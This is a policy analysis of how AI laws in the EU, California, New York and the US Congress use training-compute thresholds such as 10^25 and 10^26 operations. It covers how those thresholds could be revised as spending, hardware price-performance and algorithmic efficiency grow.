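# Setting and revising training-compute thresholds in AI law when spending and efficiency grow at different rates

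## The laws that use training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used this total to decide which models fall under their strictest rules. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher, as would a bill before the US Congress. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must typically publish a safety plan, assess whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and report serious incidents to a public authority. A developer whose models fall below it has far fewer obligations, or none.

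### What the laws count

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. Training takes an enormous number of these steps as the computer feeds text through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to reduce that error. As a rule of thumb, training the kind of model behind today's chatbots takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Training the same model on ten times as much text would put it just under the Californian threshold.

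The abbreviation FLOPs can be confusing because engineers also rate chips in operations per second. The thresholds are total numbers of operations, but even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of these laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, expands FLOPs as operations per second. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, did use a speed, but only to define the computing clusters whose operators would have had to check on their customers. A cluster would have qualified at 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days.

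A law that sets a compute threshold must also define which computing counts toward it. California's current law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." by the developer, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards the model for good results. The definition does not mention small experiments, abandoned runs or the computing that users consume once the model is on sale. It counts every operation equally, whether "integer or floating-point", regardless of how many digits the numbers have.

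### Why lawmakers chose compute

The argument that compute indicates capability rests on scaling laws, which are measured curves relating a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. When model size and training data grow together, the error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same percentage. In an influential set of these curves published in 2020, OpenAI researchers found an exponent of about 0.05. Since 10^-0.05 is 0.89, ten times the compute lowered the error by about 11 percent. Models with lower error have generally also been better at writing, coding and answering questions.

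Scaling laws give regulators only limited grounds for inferring a model's risks from its training compute. A scaling law predicts how accurately a model will guess the next token, but not the point at which the model can help somebody build a weapon. It also holds only for a given way of training, and a better method achieves the same result with less compute.

Compute has a practical advantage over test results because a developer can work it out before training starts, when planning how many chips to reserve and for how long. A rule based on test scores could apply only once there was something to test. Both Californian texts rely on this advantage. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before the initial training of a covered model began. SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to exceed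 the threshold.

The number of operations used in training also gives a rough indication of cost. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, converted both numbers into dollars. The estimate starts from Nvidia's H100 chip, which at its peak performs about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. A well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which gave $104 million. The same calculation gives $10.4 million for 10^25 operations.

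Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million on the older A100 chip, which does not support eight-bit floating-point numbers, before any such allowance and even at a rental price of $0.80 an hour. The cost of reaching a threshold therefore depends on the chip and the number format, neither of which appears in the legal definition.

The link between compute and cost matters because legislators wanted to spare small firms. SB 53's findings state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a threshold that costs $100 million to reach does this without defining a small company. SB 1047 made the link explicit by adding a $100 million cost condition to its threshold of 10^26 operations. By Clark's arithmetic, the two conditions covered nearly the same training runs in 2024. As chips became cheaper, the cost condition would have become the harder one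 to meet.

### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

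By then, other lawmakers had used the order's threshold as a reference point. According to CSIS, it remains the reference point for most US state bills, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark while drafting their own chapter on advanced models at around the same time. The negotiators settled on a threshold one-tenth as high.

Very little public information about the largest models was available to guide the choice of either threshold. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute, and outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25. On that estimate, the EU threshold was just below the best-known model of the day and so covered models that already existed, while the American threshold was about five times above it and was suited to the next generation. A few months later, Clark still had to infer from likely budgets which companies were above each threshold.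 Very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run. Many had spent more than $10 million, and Clark guessed that the French company Mistral was among them with its Mistral-Large model. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated".

The laws give little explanation for their compute thresholds. The AI Act's recitals treat cumulative training compute as one useful approximation of a model's capabilities, but they do not derive 10^25. None of the four legislative findings in SB 1047 or the sixteen in SB 53 gives a reason for 10^26. Both thresholds are powers of ten, which suggests an order-of-magnitude judgement rather than a calculation. The only compute threshold in this group with a leading digit other than one is SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, which the bill does not explain either.

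The numbers may have been reasonable choices when lawmakers made them, but anyone revising them has no original calculation to update. American legislators wrote 10^26 into law in 2025 and into a federal bill in July 2026, nearly three years after the order, probably because they carried the number over from it.

### The triggers, law by law

The table is current as of early December 2026. The entries for SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act come from the legislative texts, and those for the EU, New York and Illinois come mainly from CSIS's comparison.

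| Law or bill | Date | Compute line | Further conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological models | None | Notify the government; show testing | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 10^25 | Creates a presumption of systemic risk; the AI Office can also designate smaller models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
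| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Over 10^26; 3 × 10^25 or more for fine-tuning a covered model | Cost over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, cybersecurity, yearly outside audit, incident reports | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Over 10^26 | Heavier tier above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: transparency and incident reports. Heavier tier: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Law |
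| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue, as in SB 53 | Published safety framework, risk assessment, incident reports | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | CSIS gives no figure | CSIS gives none | Safety framework, mandatory outside evaluation, incident reports | Law |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026 | 10^26, as reported | Revenue of $50 million; heavier tier at $500 million | All: transparency and incident reports. Heavier tier: safety framework, outside audits twice a year | Discussion draft |
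| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Over 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Higher tiers: safety framework and yearly audit, then review by a licensed verifier | In House committees; a sponsor has since revised it |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of November 2026 | None reported | None reported | Government safety standards and testing, liability | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 2026 | None reported | None reported | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |

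Unlike the American thresholds, the EU's creates only a presumption. A model above 10^25 counts as posing systemic risk (roughly, harm on the scale of a whole society or market) unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, can also place a model below the threshold in this category. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must still produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. CSIS says those basic duties begin at 10^23, a figure from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act.

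SB 1047 had the most demanding conditions and duties. A model was covered only if its training compute and training cost both exceeded set limits, with the developer reasonably assessing the cost at average cloud prices when training began. A separate fine-tuning threshold applied when another company took a covered model and trained it much further. CSIS puts that threshold at 10^25 operations, but the California Legislature's text puts it at 3 × 10^25. The bill would also have made a state agency responsible for the compute thresholds from 2027. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected to selecting models by size at all: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". That objection would apply equally to a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27, since it concerns what compute measures.

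A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the cost condition. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but the second requires far less of developers, which it divides into two tiers. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework and review it every year. By default, it must send the state summaries every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

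Under the California Legislature's definitions in SB 53, any developer that trains a model past 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and owes the lighter duties, even if it is a start-up with no sales. Only the heavier duties are limited to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although CSIS describes the whole law as limited to them. The difference affects any count of the developers covered, because AI start-ups commonly spend heavily long before they earn much.

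New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law, but an earlier version used SB 1047's two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million. That version also had a second tier for distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs) that had cost at least $5 million. CSIS traces this tier to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. It points out that because the tier named only one technique, it would have missed a small, powerful model made another way. The final text drops the distillation tier and adopts California's criterion. Illinois's SB 315 differs mainly in the duties it imposes. It requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, a requirement that appeared in drafts in both California and New York but was removed before signature. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI),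 records that all three were enacted law by October 2026.

Unlike state bills that count operations, Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 uses only dollar thresholds. A developer must have spent more than $5 million on compute for the model in question and more than $100 million on compute for all its models over the previous twelve months. CSIS reads this as another attempt to cover DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million for its final run but followed hundreds of earlier experiments. A yearly total would include those experiments, which a count tied to one model leaves out.

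### The federal bills of 2026

No federal statute sets a compute threshold for AI models. The first serious proposal of 2026 was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It attracted attention mostly because it would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that, unlike the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the draft adds a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers". A LessWrong post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, puts the thresholds at 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, with heavier duties from $500 million, which is consistent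 with the Forum's description. The post adds that in practice almost every developer is either in the heavier tier or outside the scheme.

Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. The bill keeps the same compute threshold, with no revenue condition on the basic tier. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Very large developers would also have to submit to assessment by a licensed private verifier. Each tier carries the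 duties of those below it, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it.

The bill's definition of a frontier model copies California's almost word for word, with one significant change. SB 53 counts compute for "other material modifications", while the House text counts compute for any other "substantial modification". Elsewhere the bill defines that phrase as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, though releasing weights takes essentially no training compute. A developer close to the 10^26 threshold therefore cannot tell from the literal wording whether further training counts if it is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning and does not change deployment.

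Trahan has since revised her bill, the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Two other, more ambitious proposals have also appeared. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

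It is less clear whether the two newer proposals use compute to decide who is covered. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, refers to frontier models but gives no number of operations, and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no compute threshold for either bill. Summaries often omit definitions, so this is weak evidence that the bills have no such threshold. The closest provision that Hashim and colleagues describe is in SAFE, which would allow a federal agency to require bounds "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, but a bound would limit how much a developer may use, whereas a trigger only determines which duties apply.

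The choice between the two numbers is also open again at the federal level. Anthropic drafted a bill that would set the threshold at 10^25, according to a critical post by the investor David Sacks, relayed in October in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The executive branch has meanwhile acted without any threshold. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two specific Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

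## Choosing what the threshold should select

The lawmakers who chose 10^25 and 10^26 left no calculation behind, so anyone revising these numbers has to start with what they are for. A threshold is too high or too low only in relation to the models or companies it is meant to select. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists five questions for policymakers in this order: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which measurable quantity identifies those models, where to set the threshold, and which duties to impose. The paper describes these questions as interdependent, so a change in the duties can be a reason to change the number.

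### Three aims, and the direction each implies

Thresholds based on size can serve different purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report cited in SB 53's findings, gives two American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties, presumably because the paperwork would burden them heavily. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve because they are "systemically important". Lawmakers use training compute to exempt small developers, to scrutinize dangerous models, and to identify whichever models are the most advanced at the time.

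If the threshold is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as the compute needed to reach that level falls. For example, suppose models can first give expert-level help in making a biological weapon when trained with 10^26 operations. If a better training method then delivers the same capability with a third of the compute, the threshold has to drop to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to keep covering every such model.

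Heim and Koessler add that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might have to fall. Danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. If defences improve quickly enough, the threshold could stay the same or even rise.

A regulator might instead want to cover only the most advanced models at each date, because their abilities are the hardest to predict. The threshold then has to rise as developers spend more on their largest training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) formalizes this aim with thresholds that cover a model if its training compute is within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest model's to date, or at least roughly a third, a tenth or a thirtieth of it. A fixed threshold comes to cover models further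 and further behind the largest. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler placed 10^26 above the frontier because no developer had officially reported a model that large. Grok 3 passed it in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026.

The remaining aim is to cover only developers who can afford to comply, using training compute as a proxy for money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would cost the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only a small fraction of what it spends on the model. As chips get cheaper, poorer developers can reach the same threshold, so this aim also calls for raising it. It would rise more slowly than a threshold tied to the largest training runs, which grow through bigger budgets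 as well as cheaper chips.

If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year while the largest training runs grew fourfold, a regulator tracking a fixed capability would lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to 3.3 × 10^25. A regulator tracking the frontier would raise it to 4 × 10^26, which is twelve times as high. Better data on the two trends would not settle their disagreement, because they want the threshold to track different things.

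Algorithmic progress can give the same regulator reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. Heim and Koessler point out that this progress makes smaller models more capable but also lets more start-ups and academics train capable models. Lowering the threshold keeps up with the growth in capability, but it also imposes duties on the developers least able to meet them. This conflict arises mainly when a regulator tries to cover capable models and spare small developers using a compute threshold alone. A law that also has a revenue condition can lower the threshold and still exempt start-ups.

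### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, since scaling laws predict a model's error rather than the harm it could do. They still support using it because it is easy to calculate, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's secrets, and a developer cannot easily cut it without making the model worse. They conclude that it should serve as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger reporting and closer examination, including capability tests, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer must keep.

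The argument is that a crude measure should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, while a more accurate one can justify burdensome and lasting duties. Some precautions, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, may have to start at the compute threshold because waiting until after testing would be too late. Heim and Koessler would allow these as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

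Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what to examine further. In an ecological risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying the site more thoroughly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates, although the user count does not establish that the platform is harmful.

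With a filter like this, later tests can clear a harmless model that crossed the threshold, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested. This favours a low threshold, provided the law actually exempts models found to be harmless. Providers can rebut the EU's presumption, but the procedure is demanding. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the provider must supply the evidence, including actual or forecast test scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. SB 53 has no comparable procedure, so a Californian developer that crosses 10^26 with a harmless model must still meet the lighter duties.

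### The proposal to select 10 to 20 models

The most specific advice on which models to select comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that does not represent the Commission's position. It shares a main title and one author, Lennart Heim, with the 2024 paper. The study recommends using compute to find "the top 10-20 most advanced models" instead of trying to follow a fixed level of capability. It also recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

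The reasons not to lower the threshold in step with algorithmic progress are largely practical. A regulator would have to know how fast algorithms are improving at the largest scale, and Erben and colleagues consider the necessary experiments prohibitively expensive. A lower threshold would also cover many old models. Expert evaluators are scarce, and nobody knew how many models they would face. The study's forecasts for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25.

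The study gives no derivation for the figure of 10 to 20, and elsewhere it changes the figure to "top-N", with N left to a market analysis. It also lists as unresolved whether the threshold should give early warning of "what is coming down the pipeline" or cover every model at a particular level of capability. The study's recommendation makes sense for early warning but would be the wrong rule for covering every model at a given capability.

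A model is no less dangerous after it drops out of the top 20. If the fifth-ranked model in January can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so in December after twenty more advanced models have appeared, and more people may have access to it. A new model trained in December with the same compute is a bigger problem, because better algorithms may make it more capable than the January model. Yet under a rising threshold, its developer might never have to show anyone a test result.

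One reply is that regulators will have studied that level of capability when it first appeared. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise for roughly this reason, as better understanding shows that some covered models pose little risk. This reasoning holds only if the early tests find nothing alarming, since an alarming result gives the regulator more reason to examine the models that follow. Safeguards also differ between companies, so a careful leading company's record is poor evidence of how safe an imitator's model will be.

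Society may also adapt, by fixing vulnerable software or preparing for new kinds of attack, which could make a once-dangerous capability tolerable. But a model's rank falls as fast as its competitors progress, and there is no reason to expect society to adapt at the same rate.

Erben and colleagues have a better answer. They would use other legal tools to deal with the spread of capabilities and lower the threshold only as a last resort. One such tool is the EU's power to designate models below 10^25, which an alert from the Commission's scientific panel can trigger. However, a developer below the threshold normally has no duty to notify anyone, so officials must find the model themselves, and the extra duties begin only once the Commission informs the provider of its decision. California has no such power. In the findings of SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature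 acknowledged that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and left them to later legislation.

The objection therefore rules out using rank as the only test of whether the law applies to a model. Ranking is still a sensible way to decide which models a small team of evaluators should examine. An office that can examine fifteen models closely should probably start with the fifteen most advanced, but that doesn't mean the developer of the sixteenth should have no legal duties.

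### What each error costs

Over-capture costs developers money and takes up time that regulators could spend on dangerous models. The Center for Data Innovation calls it a "compliance tax" on models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Erben and colleagues worry most about smaller developers and research institutions, which might stay out of the European market. Under-capture usually has no serious consequences, because most models below the threshold will do no great harm. In rare cases, however, a dangerous model reaches the public without anyone having been required to check it for danger.

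A simple calculation accounts for both errors. Covering a model is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe if its developer has no extra duties, r is the share of that risk that the duties remove, L is the loss, and C is the cost of the duties to the developer and the regulator.

In this example, L is $1 billion, the property damage above which SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic. The other inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Light duties cost $100,000 per model and remove 5 percent of the risk, while heavy duties cost $20 million per model and remove half. The chance of a catastrophe grows in proportion to training compute.

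| Training compute | Assumed chance of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided by light duties (cost: $0.1 million) | Expected loss avoided by heavy duties (cost: $20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.05% | $0.025 million | $0.25 million |
| 10^25 | 0.5% | $0.25 million | $2.5 million |
| 10^26 | 5% | $2.5 million | $25 million |

Light duties are worth their cost at 10^25 and heavy duties only at 10^26, with exact break-even points of 4 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^25. This fits Heim and Koessler's rule that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. But the threshold depends on the cost per unit of risk removed. In the example, heavy duties cost 200 times as much as light ones but remove only ten times as much risk. If they removed 200 times as much, both kinds of duty would have the same threshold.

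Nobody has measured p for real models, and a larger loss would lower both thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises regulators facing this kind of uncertainty to build in margins of safety and "err on the side of safety". Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a buffer of about an order of magnitude, since developers may later find ways to make an already trained model more capable. Such caution is affordable when the duties are light. In the example, each extra model caught by a tenfold margin costs $100,000 under light duties and $20 million under heavy ones, which also use up evaluators' time.

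By this reasoning, the EU's threshold should be higher than California's, but it is lower. The EU attaches heavy duties to 10^25, including the adversarial testing that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. California attaches only its lighter tier of duties to 10^26, and these cost little enough to justify a threshold below the EU's. The EU's rebuttal procedure only partly corrects this mismatch.

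### The aims that the EU and California state

Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses 10^25 only as evidence that a model has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definition depends on how a model compares with the frontier, not on how dangerous it is. Heim and Koessler argue that the definition must refer to a moving set of models, because legislators would have named a year if they had meant the best models of that year. The Commission agrees in its guidelines that the definition does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities". Its test is whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models" when the provider notifies the Commission, but the guidelines do not specify how many models that includes. The proposal to select 10 to 20 models would supply that number.

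The Act is less clear about which way the threshold should move. Its explanatory text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls for adjusting the threshold to reflect changes such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", without giving a direction. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper computing lets more developers train a model with 10^25 operations without making that model more dangerous, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to spare small firms. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it if the Act targeted a fixed level of capability. But the Act's definition is relative, so an improvement that every developer shares leaves the ranking by compute roughly unchanged. If one developer trains an unusually capable model with little compute, the Commission can designate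 that model individually. The relative definition is therefore a reason to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

California's statute uses a compute threshold to identify models at the frontier and a revenue condition to identify companies with the ability to pay. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates needed to keep "frontier model" applied to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" applied to "well-resourced" companies. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft combined the two aims, describing the bill's target as "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development".

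SB 53 addresses danger through the duties it places on large developers, which must assess catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by fixed amounts of harm, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, regardless of where the frontier is. A company behind the frontier could build a model capable of that much harm without having to assess the risk. Lowering the 10^26-operation threshold to cover such a company would require the Legislature to adopt a different aim from the one it set for the department's yearly review.

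## Estimating growth in spending, hardware and algorithmic efficiency

To keep covering the same capabilities, a threshold has to fall as algorithmic efficiency improves. To follow the frontier, it has to rise as developers spend more on training runs and each dollar buys more computing. Researchers can estimate growth in spending and in computing per dollar fairly well, but their estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ widely. A regulator who tracks capability therefore has much less reliable estimates to work from than one who tracks the frontier.

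### How the growth rates fit together

The training compute of a run is the money spent on it multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. If spending on the largest runs grows by a factor of s each year and hardware price-performance by a factor of h, then training compute grows by a factor of

g = s × h

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains public databases on AI models and chips, estimates all three rates. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, puts annual growth at 3.5 times for training costs and 1.49 times for chip performance per dollar. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute that the institute estimates directly. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of cost and compute often start from the same data on how many chips a developer used and for how long.

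Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If training methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a model trained today with 10^26 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26, the number of operations needed to match it with 2024 methods. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the effective compute of the largest runs grows by a factor of g × a, or s × h × a, each year.

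### Training compute

The commonly cited estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year comes from an Epoch AI analysis of models released up to May 2024. Epoch estimated each model's training compute and fitted an exponential trend against release dates. Across all notable models since 2010, a group that includes highly cited, record-setting and widely used ones, compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. It grew by a factor of 5.3 a year among models that ranked in the ten largest at release, which is closer to the trend that a threshold tied to the frontier would follow.

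The estimated growth rate depends more on the choice of models and dates than those intervals suggest. Growth in training compute among the ten largest models slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. That figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3 times a year. Training compute for notable language models grew by 9.5 times a year from mid-2017, but these models started with less compute and were catching up with the largest models in other fields. After they caught up in about 2020, growth among the largest language models fell to about five times a year.

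Epoch AI checked its growth rate by extrapolating from OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020. At four times a year, the largest training run would reach 4 × 10^25 operations by December 2023, and at five times a year it would reach 8 × 10^25. Google announced Gemini Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates that the model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26. That is nearly 1,700 times GPT-3's total after just over five years, or growth of about 4.3 times a year, which is also between four and five.

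Growth since then is harder to establish. Epoch AI currently estimates fivefold growth since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. But it acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Even the estimates it labels "confident" in *Data on AI Models* are accurate only to within a factor of three, and the "speculative" ones to within a factor of thirty.

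The largest training run does not have to grow every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, and it includes reinforcement learning. A trend fitted to six years of data can therefore be accurate overall but forecast the next twelve months poorly. Growth of 4.5 times a year is a sensible middle value for planning, but nobody has measured the rate for 2026.

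### Spending and hardware

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by spreading the price of the computing cluster over its useful life and counting the share that covers the run's duration. About half of the total is for chips, and the rest is for other equipment and energy. In September 2025, Epoch AI's database page listed these costs as growing 2.4 times a year, compared with 3.5 times on its current dashboard. With hardware improving by 1.49 times a year, training compute would grow 3.6 times a year at the lower rate.

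Number formats may explain part of the shortfall. A chip can perform more operations per second when each number has fewer bits, and developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then to 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI attributes an eightfold efficiency gain over ten years to this change, or about 23 percent a year. Its hardware series excludes this gain because it multiplies operations by the number of bits each uses. Laws such as SB 53 count every operation equally, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can get roughly twice as many countable operations for the same money. The total counted under the law can therefore grow faster than spending and the hardware series predict.

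The hardware series comes from Epoch AI's records of chip sales, which cover 24 chips. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the amount buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Older estimates were closer to 30 percent. Epoch AI's earlier method used the release prices of eight-chip servers, whereas the new one gives more weight to the chips that sold in the largest numbers.

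Progress was very uneven around the 49 percent average. Price-performance improved by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The series also relies on manufacturers' peak specifications, which real training runs do not reach, and on purchase prices, which can move in the opposite direction from rental prices. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30 percent that year because computing was scarce. Such an increase would have affected a law like SB 1047, which valued training at average cloud prices.

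### From total investment to one training run

Reported figures for AI investment are far larger than the cost of any training run. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion across the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. By Clark's 2024 method, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, less than a thousandth of that amount.

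Some of the $700 billion pays for data-centre leases and power contracts that will supply computing only in later years. Many of the chips already running do other work. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's supply. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI.

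A developer's own compute bill is a better guide, but it covers much more than training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported Anthropic's costs for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, growing fourfold a year. These figures include the cost of answering users' requests and running research experiments. Spending plans are even less informative. The maximum reported in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) equals about fourteen years of spending at the third quarter's rate.

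*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that in 2027 the leading developer will use 35 percent of its computing for research experiments, 20 percent for generating artificial training data, and only about 20 percent for training runs. Dean says this breakdown depends heavily on a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research. It still shows how a developer's total computing could grow faster than the computing it uses for training runs.

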